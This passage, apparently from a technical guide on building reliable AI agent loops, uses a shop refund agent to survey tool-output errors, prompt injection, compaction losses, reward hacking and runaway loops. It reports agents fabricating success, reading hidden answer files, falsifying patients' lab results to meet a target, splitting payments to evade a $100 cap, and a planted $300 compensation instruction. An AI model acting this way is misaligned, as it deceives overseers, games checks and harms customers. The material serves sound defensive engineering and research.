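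To separate these, he proposes running the same task many times at each of several lengths, with deliberate errors in some of the runs. A developer can do this on a small scale without METR's data. For the refund agent, they could run batches of one, five and twenty requests and plant a wrong order number in the history of half the runs. Comparing the error rates on later requests in the two halves gives an estimate of *b*, and the number of turns before the agent notices the planted number gives an estimate of *r*.

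## Checking what a tool output adds to the context

A wrong order number can get into the refund agent's history even if no experimenter plants it. The eight-line loop doesn't check a tool output before line 7 adds it to the context. An output can cause errors in later turns in four ways: it can be false or out of date, it can report success for an action that failed, the model can misread it, or it can contain text that the model treats as an instruction. Any of these could happen while the agent handles the refund for the cracked $38 kettle.

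| Problem | What enters the context | What the later turns do |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The lookup reads last night's copy of the database, which doesn't show that a clerk refunded the kettle this morning | Pay another $38 |
| False success | The payment tool returns "paid" as soon as it has sent the request, and the bank rejects it an hour later | Send a confirmation for money that never arrives |
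| Misreading | The record gives $38 for the kettle and $83 for the whole order, and the model takes $83 as the kettle's price | Pay $83 |
| Injected instruction | The complaint ends with a line made to look like a shop notice, which adds $300 in compensation to every refund today | Pay $338, and perhaps add $300 to other customers' refunds |

The shop could prevent the duplicate refund by querying the live database, and the false confirmation by having the payment tool wait for the bank. Better tools wouldn't prevent the $83 or the $338 payment, because the record was correct and the customer did write the line about compensation.

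### Errors without an error message

Models are good at noticing a failed tool call when it returns an explicit error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares, and made one tool call go wrong in each faulty run. Some of these calls returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, while others returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to be right.

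Kraishan then added a line to the prompt telling the agent to check each result. Detection of wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% without the line to 59.6% with it. This gives little support for the most obvious remedy, though the test covered only two closely related models.

A truncated result is particularly hard to catch because everything in it may be true. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) broke tool calls in 30 tasks and checked four agents' final answers against the correct ones. In one run, a file read returned half the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3% of runs with partial data, compared with 15.3% of runs where the system denied access to a file. When the researchers broke the same call each time and changed only what it returned, partial data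 still led to fabricated answers more often than an explicit denial did (35.2% versus 16.0%).

In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agents repeated a suspicious call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data the first time it appears and bases its answer on it.

It is less clear whether reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of faulty runs. But Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. Kaynar and colleagues counted wrong final answers, while Kraishan counted remarks about a tool result. A reasoning model might notice a fault and work around it without mentioning it.

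The easiest improvement is to have the tool report its failures. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that after a tool failed, agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state for the agent to report cut this dishonesty by about a factor of ten. A similar instruction had a much smaller effect in tests by Kaynar and colleagues, and none on truncated data, where the agent doesn't know that anything is missing. If a lookup tool returns "12 of 24 rows", the agent can see that the data is incomplete.

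### False reports of success

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to move into a project's directory at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project's version history and learned that it was not in a project.

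The model can also write the false report itself. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent was booking travel. The agent clicked through to the next page without taking the snapshot that would have shown it the page, then wrote that it could see the reservation details. It went on to create two real calendar events with flight numbers, times and the status "confirmed". Once its claim was in the context, the agent relied on it in later turns as it would on a tool output.

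In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls a claim of completion false success when the environment contradicts it, such as when an agent says it has submitted a return request but no return exists. Across two benchmarks, individual models' rates of false success ranged from 13% to 89%. On one benchmark, the rate was 3% for tasks where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44% to 52% for tasks where none could. These groups of tasks may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Language models used as judges often missed false success because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done.

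### Where the error enters a failed run

Finding out how often a bad entry in the context determines a run's outcome requires studying many runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents. For each run, they looked for the earliest error whose effects reached the final failure, any evidence that contradicted it, and controls that could have caught it.

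In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of these errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information, 26% were inventions, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped. Some inventions were placeholders. An agent would pass a made-up path such as "path_to_local_copy" to a tool, and the tool would report success.

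In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 41 they had it in their input but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Wang and colleagues conclude that the evidence went unused in 88% of the runs that had it.

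In 34 runs, an agent reacted to signs of trouble, for example by retrying or replanning. None of these reactions completely removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it.

A new plan changes the agent's next action but may leave the old belief in its context. Suppose the refund agent has looked up order 4417 by mistake, and the payment tool rejects $380 as too large for a single payment. The agent plans to pay in two parts, and when that fails too, it offers store credit. Both plans are sensible responses to the error message, but they would compensate the wrong customer because they are based on the belief that order 4417 is the one in the complaint. In the recovery model from the previous section, these changes of plan leave *r* at zero. To recover, the agent has to return to the complaint, look up the correct order, 4471, and mark the earlier record as irrelevant.

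Wang and colleagues saw this in Magentic-One, a system whose coordinating agent checks for loops. The agent often detected a loop and made a new plan, but the belief behind the loop remained and the loop came back in another form. For a similar reason, they judged that restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

They also found a false result that came from the harness. In 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these 25, the failure is labeled in the published data as the fault of an agent other than the coordinator. This finding is more reliable than the others because it comes from a plain text search.

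A language model, Claude, annotated the 95 runs, and Wang and colleagues have no comparable human annotations. They did compare Claude's starting points with existing human labels for the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs. Claude also made the judgements about controls by reading the records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Because every run failed, the study can't show how often successful runs also contain contradicting evidence.

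### How successful coding runs differ

Zhao and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones. They annotated 1,794 runs by coding agents, 610 of them successful, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks scored by automated tests. The runs covered seven models and three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, but two people reviewed each failed run in full and decided the final labels. The models, which include Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are from 2025, so the failure rates may be out of date.

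In the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the median run lasted 27 steps. The typical run reached a point from which it never recovered one step after that error. The first visible sign of failure came at a median of step 16.

Errors were also common in the successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. Signs of an error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Where they did, agents responded to at least one in time in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. This difference makes the unused evidence in the 95 failed runs look more like a cause of failure. However, the annotators knew how each run had ended, which may have affected what they counted as a response.

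False premises, meaning unverified assumptions about the task or the environment, caused 30.7% of the decisive errors. Misread output caused 4.4% and ignored signals another 4.1%. These categories are hard to separate. In one run, a command returned "sudo: not found", which meant only that a program for running commands as administrator was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and set up a shared folder in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues count this as a false premise, but it began with a misreading, so 4.4% is probably too low for misreading as the term is used here.

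Agents wasted the most work when they misdiagnosed the problem. In 24% of failed runs, they spent most of their time after the point of no return repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after that point. Agents also fabricated a success in 26% of failed runs, usually at or after the point of no return.

### Instructions hidden in tool outputs

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and has no certain way to tell them apart. Anyone who can write something the agent will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a refund request, can therefore try to give it orders. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the orders arrive through the material the agent is working on, not from its user. Kai Greshake and colleagues described it in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. In *LLM agents security duality*,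 Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use the term "instruction boundary collapse" for the underlying failure to separate instructions from data.

Injected text can do more damage in an agent loop than in a chatbot that answers a single question, because the harness sends the text to the model again at every later turn. The line about $300 in compensation arrives with the kettle complaint and is still in the context when the agent opens the next customer's request. The model may copy the line into its own notes as shop policy, and compaction may then keep the policy but drop the fact that a customer wrote it. If the agent stores notes between runs, the false policy can carry over into later runs.

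Attack success rates vary widely with the model and with what the attacker can do. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark, InjecAgent, in which attacks on a GPT-4 agent succeeded in 24% of 1,054 cases. GPT-4 is now old, so this figure is weak evidence about current models.

### What compaction and truncation drop

Truncation cuts text, often the oldest part of the conversation or the end of a long output. Compaction keeps what the summarizing model selects as important. Either can remove a limit that the user set early on. The user states it once, and it may not come up again for hours because it concerns something the agent has not yet tried to do.

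Suppose the shop's manager starts the morning by telling the agent to ask her before refunding more than $100. After forty small refunds, the harness compacts the context to "40 refunds paid, all confirmations sent, continue with the queue". This summary is accurate but omits the manager's instruction, so when the next request is for a $380 refund on a coffee machine, the agent pays it without asking her.

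*Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026) repeats Anthropic's warning about early instructions, but neither source measures how often a summary drops them. Wang and colleagues describe a less visible loss, in which a summary turns "not checked" into "verified". In the refund case, "payment sent, waiting for the bank" could become "refunded", and the agent would have no reason to check again in later turns.

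### Record the source of each stored fact

The first check belongs at line 7, where the harness adds the output to the context. Along with each fact that the agent will rely on later, the harness can store where it came from and when:

```
fact:     order 4471, kettle, $38, not refunded
source:   order lookup, turn 2, nightly copy
read at:  09:14
checked:  no
used in:  payment request, turn 3
```

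The entry "nightly copy" shows that the refund status may be out of date. The last line lets the harness find the payment request again if the fact turns out to be wrong. Wang and colleagues propose records of this kind so that a changed fact also invalidates the conclusions that depend on it. They judged source records to be the most direct control in 20 of their 95 runs, more than any other control. Most of those 20 runs involved invented claims, which a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected.

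*HarnessBridge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design. A small model selects which parts of the history the main model receives, but the harness keeps the full history as the authoritative record, and each compressed statement must be grounded in a specific passage of it. With GPT-5.4 on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, the success rate was 53.9%, the same as with the benchmark's standard harness, while the average input fell from 9.41 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) to 0.99 million. A harness can therefore greatly shorten the context and keep its sources without lowering the success rate, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source links.

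Keeping source records takes some storage and a fair amount of programming, since a correction has to reach every place that used the old fact. The records also don't prevent misreading, as in the case of the $83 payment, which would have an accurate source.

### Read the environment again before consequential actions

Just before line 6 runs a payment, the harness can look up the order in the live database and compare it with the payment request. This adds one read and a short delay. It would catch the duplicate kettle refund, as long as the harness reads the live database and not the nightly copy.

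The comparison also has to include the customer's original message. If the agent has the wrong order number, looking up 4417 again returns the same coffee machine, and everything appears to match. The harness can catch the mistake by taking the number from the complaint instead of from the agent's notes. After the payment, the harness should likewise check the status with the bank instead of relying on "paid".

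Wang and colleagues judged that re-checking beliefs against the environment would have applied to 43% of their runs. In Serval's ledger, a steady supply of true counts corrected the model, which gives this some experimental support. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a small wrapper that reads the real state after an uncertain result, before the agent tries again. The paper reports better reliability with the same model.

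Re-reading can't help when the tools don't expose the relevant state. Even when they do, a clerk may refund the kettle in the second between the check and the payment. The payment service can guard against this by rejecting the request if the order record has changed since the harness checked it.

### Keep instructions apart from data

The harness can mark tool outputs as untrusted text, and developers can train models to give such text less authority. Both measures depend on the model following its instructions. A stronger method restricts what untrusted text can affect. CaMeL, one of the controls that Wang and colleagues compare, keeps the trusted sequence of steps separate from untrusted data and checks how each piece of data may be used. In a refund system built this way, the shop's instructions would fix the steps, and the amount would come from the database. The complaint could supply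 only an order number and a reason, so the line about $300 could not reach the payment tool.

A strict separation makes tasks harder or impossible when the data must determine what happens next, as when a user asks an agent to carry out whatever an e-mail requests. Rules for individual tool calls leave the agent more useful, but someone has to write them, and they stop only the cases that their author foresaw.

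The 2026 evidence is stronger on the limits of these defences than on their success rates. Wang and colleagues compare what each defence assumes and guarantees, not how well it works. They list attacks adapted to the defence as a remaining risk for guard models and trained resistance. They also cite a 2026 study by James Peters-Gill and colleagues, which found that CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent doesn't carry over when one agent calls another as a tool. In their own runs, separating instructions from data would have reached only 4%, but those runs used ordinary question-answering and programming tasks, not attacks.

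### Use a judge that reads the ignored evidence

A judge is a second model, or a program, that examines the agent's work before the harness accepts it. Wang and colleagues estimated that a judge with access to the unused evidence would have reached 74% of their runs, the highest figure for any control. A judge that reads only the agent's summary of events has much less evidence to examine.

Kaynar and colleagues built and tested such a monitor. Their first version asked a language model whether the final answer was made up. It rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 and 46 times in 118 rejections). The later version uses code where it can, to look for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and to recalculate totals from the rows the agent retrieved. Its last check uses a language model to judge whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked.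 A model also reviews the agent's steps during the run once an error has appeared.

With this monitor, the share of faulty runs with correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share with fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The step-by-step review needed an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. The monitor also used a stronger model than any of the agents did. On truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In about two-thirds of those runs, the monitor never acted because no error had appeared, and a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

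Zhao and colleagues had less success with a model that read coding runs as they unfolded. When it flagged a run as past recovery, it was right 82% of the time, but at best it caught 28.8% of such runs. Without the task's requirements, it caught 18.2%. A judge for the refund agent therefore needs the shop's rules, the customer's message and the raw order record. It probably should not see the agent's closing message, because confident wording easily swayed the judges in Advani's study.

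Adding more judges helps little if they all read the same stale record. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luca Zanolini of monitors that approve payments. In that study, every reliable way of fooling the monitors exploited a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, counting independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best voting rule blocked 7.4%.

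### Restate the user's limits after compaction

Anthropic's remedy, a file for lasting rules, also works for limits that the user sets during a run, if the harness copies them into the file word for word. This adds a few lines of input to each request. Momeu and colleagues use a similar arrangement in Crustify, which generates code that connects two programming languages. Crustify builds every agent's prompt from one shared specification and gives each agent a small batch of work to keep its context short. HarnessBridge puts open constraints ahead of the rest of the history.

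None of these sources tests whether restating limits changes what an agent does. In Serval's ledger, repeating the true count worked but repeating the task's rules did not, which is a reason for caution.

The manager's $100 limit is too important to depend on a reminder alone. The developer can also build it into the payment tool, so that the tool blocks any larger payment until the manager approves it. The limit then holds even if the agent no longer takes it into account.

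## Choosing the signal the agent tries to improve

Suppose the refund agent's tools all work, its records are current, and no customer has hidden an instruction in a complaint. The shop then adds a tool that gives the agent an accurate count of the complaints it has closed this hour. The agent can raise the count by working better, but also by paying every claim without reading it or by closing cases it hasn't solved.

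Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score without serving the goal behind the score. It is best known from training, which adjusts a model's parameters to earn higher scores. In an agent loop, the parameters stay fixed, but the score enters the context and influences what the model does next. Reward hacking that arises this way within a run is called in-context reward hacking.

### Refining an output or a policy

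Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt gave the first full statement of the problem in their 2024 paper *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, which describes two mechanisms. In output refinement, the model keeps revising one piece of work in response to feedback on it. In policy refinement, the feedback changes how the model chooses its actions.

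The refund agent could do either. It might keep rewording its closing e-mail to get fewer customer replies, and find that leaving out the shop's phone number works. Or it might request a $380 refund, learn that the payment tool blocks anything above $100 without the manager's approval, and send four payments of $95.

In the 2024 paper's experiment on output refinement, a model rewrote tweets to attract more engagement. The tweets also became more toxic, according to a summary in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), by a separate group led by Jane Pan. Simulated readers supplied the reactions, so the experiment had no human check.

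Pan and colleagues used two copies of GPT-3.5 to revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. In each round, one copy scored the essay and suggested improvements, and the other rewrote it. Each version was also scored by three people using the same scoring guide, and nobody saw more than one version from the same run.

The judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. In one published run, the second revision reworded the opening and added two sentences spelling out the story's lesson, and the judge's score for depth went from 7 to 9.

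When GPT-3.5 scored the same versions one at a time, without the history, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop. The inflation was no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the history. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are long out of date, but the result still suggests giving a judge only the current version. A judge's advice may be of little use even then. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) found no judge whose critiques improved answers across types of task, partly because the critiques focused on style.

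In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on policy refinement had agents play ten games of Wordle in a row, with every earlier game still in the context. A hidden file contained the answer, and the software recorded any attempt to read it. Each game had a new answer, so agents mainly carried over their way of playing. In 20 runs with each of three models, agents often played several games before first opening the file, and after that they nearly always opened it again. Two other models never opened the file in this setup. An agent that has found the file no longer has to search for it, which may explain much of the repetition.

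Policies can also drift without any such discovery. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), longer runs and unreliable tools both made travel-planning agents less likely to meet the user's explicit requirements, even when the itineraries looked workable. The cause may be ordinary loss of accuracy over a long context rather than policy drift, but a builder would see the same failure in either case.

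### Why a test with one round of feedback misses it

A test that scores only the agent's first answer never returns the score to the agent. In the essay experiment, such a test would have ended before the judge and the people began to disagree.

Suppose an agent always tries an honest solution first and, after each rejection, has a 10% chance of switching to a shortcut. On a task with no honest solution, the agent never takes a shortcut if the test allows only one submission. With ten submissions, it has nine rejections to react to, and the chance of a shortcut is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

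*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the effect by changing the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. Agents were told to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed the tests had cheated. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on one version of the tasks. Most of the cheating therefore occurred without the extra rounds, perhaps because the agents could read the tests before submitting.

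Longer loops don't reliably fix the problem either. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, but not the held-out tests, which checked the same features in combination. The gap between the two pass rates persisted as the agents took more steps, and in several setups it widened, especially among the worst runs.

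### Agents that exploit tests and targets

Most agents on SpecBench passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored the expected results for the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap on SpecBench as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent may build two features that work separately but fail together because it programs poorly. Weaker models had larger gaps, which we would expect if many of the failures were of this kind. In both cases, though, the score misleads someone who relies on the visible tests.

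*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) made the shortcut easier to identify by planting it in the data. Agents built prediction models, scored them on a public test set and revised them until time ran out. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. The lookup didn't help on a held-out set, which contained new users or devices.

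Model judges labeled the run as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions on runs by seven agents. The rate was 82.5% on the lookup task but 16.3% on a task where the data contained no pattern to learn. The judges saw the held-out scores before deciding, so the large gaps in the runs they flagged don't independently confirm their labels. In most of the runs that both judges flagged, the agent had shown awareness of the problem, for example by naming the shortcut.

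Business targets can have the same effect as test scores. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. Its screening program correctly counted 30. The agent changed the laboratory results of the other 25 patients and called the changes data corrections.

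Across 40 such scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no deliberate violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 62.8%. Nine of the twelve models had rates of 25% or more. Rates were often similar whether the prompt only mentioned the target or required the result. Because the scenarios put the target and the rules in direct conflict, Li and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates for real deployments.

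### What METR measured with GPT-5.6 Sol

Reward hacking also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. It is different from how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The result depended mostly on how METR scored runs where it detected cheating.

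| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had run in the same harness.

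The choice of scoring rule can change the estimate more than twentyfold, so the 270-hour figure doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol can do 270 hours of honest work. Even the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, could be too high if some cheating went undetected. It could also be too low, since the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it had not cheated. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

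METR did not compare runs with and without repeated feedback, so its results don't show how much of the cheating came from that feedback. METR suspects that the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often the models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

### The refund agent and the count of closed complaints

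Suppose two-thirds of the shop's complaints are valid, the average claim is $40, and the queue never runs out. The agent sees the count after every case.

| What the agent does | Time per case | Closed per hour | Harm outside the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order and decides | 5 minutes | 12 | None |
| Pays every claim without looking | 2 minutes | 30 | $400 paid on invalid claims |
| Closes every case without a refund | 1 minute | 60 | 40 customers with valid claims unpaid |

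An agent that helps nobody gets the highest count of closed cases. It may arrive at this policy by accident. For example, it sends one customer a long form, the customer gives up, and the case closes after a minute. That quick success is then in the model's context when it chooses how to handle the next complaint. Unlike the false reports of success in the previous section, every entry is accurate, because the case did close and the count did rise.

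Replacing the count with a model's estimate of customer satisfaction may not help. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) describes support conversations in which customers sounded neutral and a model predicted a satisfaction score of 4 out of 5, but the customers gave a 1. One customer had asked why a refund was so convoluted.

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested a situation close to the shop's. Five service agents dealt with one customer in turn, and each could pay compensation up to its own limit, while a company rule capped the total. The payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs across ten models. Under stronger pressure to meet performance targets, the agents paid more and checked the payment history less often. Ma and colleagues designed the setup to expose this failure, so the rate of 47 in 60 doesn't predict how often it would happen in a real shop. The cause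 is the same as with the four $95 payments, where each is within its limit but the total isn't.

### Comparing the remedies

The shop could use several signals, counting reopened complaints as well as closed ones, but if it combines them into one score, the agent can make up for reopened complaints by closing more. Suppose each closed complaint earns one point and each reopened one loses two. If half of the 40 unpaid customers complain again, closing all 60 complaints without a refund scores 60 − 40 = 20 points, more than the 12 for honest work. A penalty of three points would bring the score down to zero, but the shop can't choose the penalty well until it knows how many customers give up instead of complaining again.

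Keeping signals separate makes it easier for a person to spot a mismatch between them. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes loops in which one model rewrote another's instructions to raise a judge's scores, mainly for contract review. In one case, the judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the optimizer instructed the agent to include them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects didn't change. Someone who saw only the pass rate would have thought the agent had improved a lot. This evidence comes from one engineer's field report on small sets of cases, but the mechanism is easy to check for in other systems.

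**The agent should not be able to trade a constraint for a higher score.** A rule in the prompt is a weak constraint because the model can weigh it against the score. Prasad and colleagues added a warning against the planted shortcuts, and reward hacking fell by only 6.2 points. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, strict wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short programming tasks, but GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time on larger tasks under similarly strict instructions.

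The $100 limit in the shop's payment tool is stronger, but it should apply to the total refunded on an order so that it stops the four small payments. The tool should also cap that total at the order's price. When Ma and colleagues repaired the controls in their workflow without changing the models or the task, none of 20 new runs exceeded the cap. However, all 20 used the same model setup, and an auditing model still reported other problems in nine of them. Similarly, a cap on refunds doesn't help customers whose cases the agent closes without paying them.

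**Some checks should be hidden from the agent.** A held-out check can reveal harms that no rule anticipated. Each week, someone at the shop could phone 20 customers whose complaints the agent had closed and ask whether they had received what they were owed. If the answers go back into the agent's context, they become another score for it to raise. Such information can leak, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol made submissions that revealed hidden tests.

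Small samples make it hard to tell whether a change helped. On Wahi's largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases that guided the changes and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden cases, which suggests a real improvement. Most of the other hidden sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case moved the result by 12 to 25 points.

Wahi also deliberately includes a case that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a faulty test that required an agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. Agents that had found stored answers passed all 47 cases, including that one. Without access to the answers, the agent passed 68.1% of the cases.

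**Return less feedback.** Zhong and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of costs and benefits, although their models are from 2025.

| Change | Cheating on impossible tasks | Success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No repeated submissions | Falls from 38% to 33% on average | Falls from 83% to 80% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Falls from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3 | Falls slightly |
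| Hidden tests | Falls to near zero | Falls |

Cutting rounds helps modestly and has a modest downside. The option to stop works much better for the two OpenAI models, probably because it gives the agent a legitimate way to end a task it can't complete. It has much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The easiest change for the shop is to leave the count out of the context. The manager can still use it in her own reports, and the agent doesn't need it to decide whether a kettle was broken. I would add the cap on total refunds next, since it prevents a loss that the manager would otherwise learn about only later, through the weekly phone calls.

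### Telling persistence from reward hacking

Pressure to improve a signal also makes an agent useful. A coding agent that stops at the first failed test is of little help, and the extra submissions that increased cheating also raised honest success from 80% to 83%. A goal does not always lead to misconduct, either. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, agents that simply had to maximise net income never traded with or messaged their direct rival. Claude Opus 4.7's record under pressure in the clinical-trial study also suggests that an agent can face a target without breaking rules to meet it.

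The objection is right about feedback in general, so a builder has to check how a particular agent uses it. One way is to compare the signal the agent sees with a held-out measure over successive rounds. If both rise, the agent is probably getting better at the task, but if only the visible signal rises, more rounds will mostly widen the gap. In Prasad and colleagues' accuracy-scored runs, the median gap was 0.5 percentage points in runs the judges considered honest and 25 points in those they flagged.

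Another useful test is to give an agent deliberately wrong feedback. *COBALT* (2026) gives coding models incorrect test cases that they cannot edit, so a model has to keep a correct program even when it fails them. Even recent models often changed the program to fit the wrong tests. This kind of test should also include correct feedback on faulty programs, because otherwise an agent that ignores every failed test case would look trustworthy.

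The shop can run a similar test with a complaint about an order that doesn't exist. An agent trying to raise the number of closed complaints marks it closed, while a persistent agent searches under the customer's name, asks her for the order number again, and then passes the case to a person with the complaint still open.

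## Limiting how long the loop runs and what it spends

A refund agent that can't find an order should ask the customer for the number again or pass the case to a person. If it keeps searching, the cap in line 2 of the eight-line program eventually ends the run, but many real programs have no such cap. A runaway loop is a run that keeps calling models or tools without making progress and has no limit to end it.

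A run can be long without being a runaway loop. A coding agent on its 300th turn may be doing well if more tests pass every hour. An agent that repeats the same search under a cap of twenty turns wastes money, but it will stop. Activity is also an unreliable sign of progress, because an agent can edit a file on every turn and leave the program as broken as it was.

### How runs get stuck

Some loops retry without a limit. Hou and colleagues describe one in LiteRAG, a public software project, where a planning step keeps asking the model for a plan until the program can read the reply. The code discards reading errors, and if a later check rejects the plan, it marks the step as unsuccessful and repeats the same model call. If the model keeps using the wrong format, the loop will therefore keep producing unusable plans. An assistant published by NVIDIA handles an empty reply by adding "Respond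 with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again, so each failure also makes the next request longer.

A false belief can keep an agent waiting. Suppose the network drops the refund agent's payment request, but the agent believes the bank is processing it. The agent checks the status, sees no update, and checks again. Each check is reasonable given that belief, but more waiting won't correct the belief.

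*Vending-Bench*, published in 2025 by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, gave early examples of this. Language models ran a simulated vending-machine business, using more than 20 million tokens per run. All the models had some runs that went off course, for instance after they misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and they rarely recovered once they were in a loop. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context filled up. The models they tested are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

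Other agents keep making small changes to an action that can't work. If the order database is down, the refund agent might search for "4471", then "#4471", then the customer's name, then her email address. Each attempt looks new, but any search would fail.

### A scan of 6,549 projects

Hou and colleagues call a feedback path in a program an "infinite agentic loop" if it can keep triggering costly steps without an effective limit. The term describes the code, so a program can contain such a loop even if every run so far has ended after two turns.

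To find these loops, the researchers built IAL-Scan, a tool that reads source code without running it. It finds steps that can lead back to themselves, including through connections that an agent framework (ready-made software for building agents) creates behind the scenes. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. The researchers scanned 6,549 Python projects from GitHub that use at least one of eight frameworks. The code analysis found 340 candidates, GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, across 47 projects.

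| Pattern | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations among agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflows that return to an earlier step without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the process without a limit | 7 |
| Repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

The root cause of all 68 failures was that no strong bound covered the repeated path. The other causes overlap. A tool's result drove the retries in 28 cases, the model's output determined when to stop in 26, and 23 had no proper exit. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 could increase the cost of model calls and 19 could fill the context.

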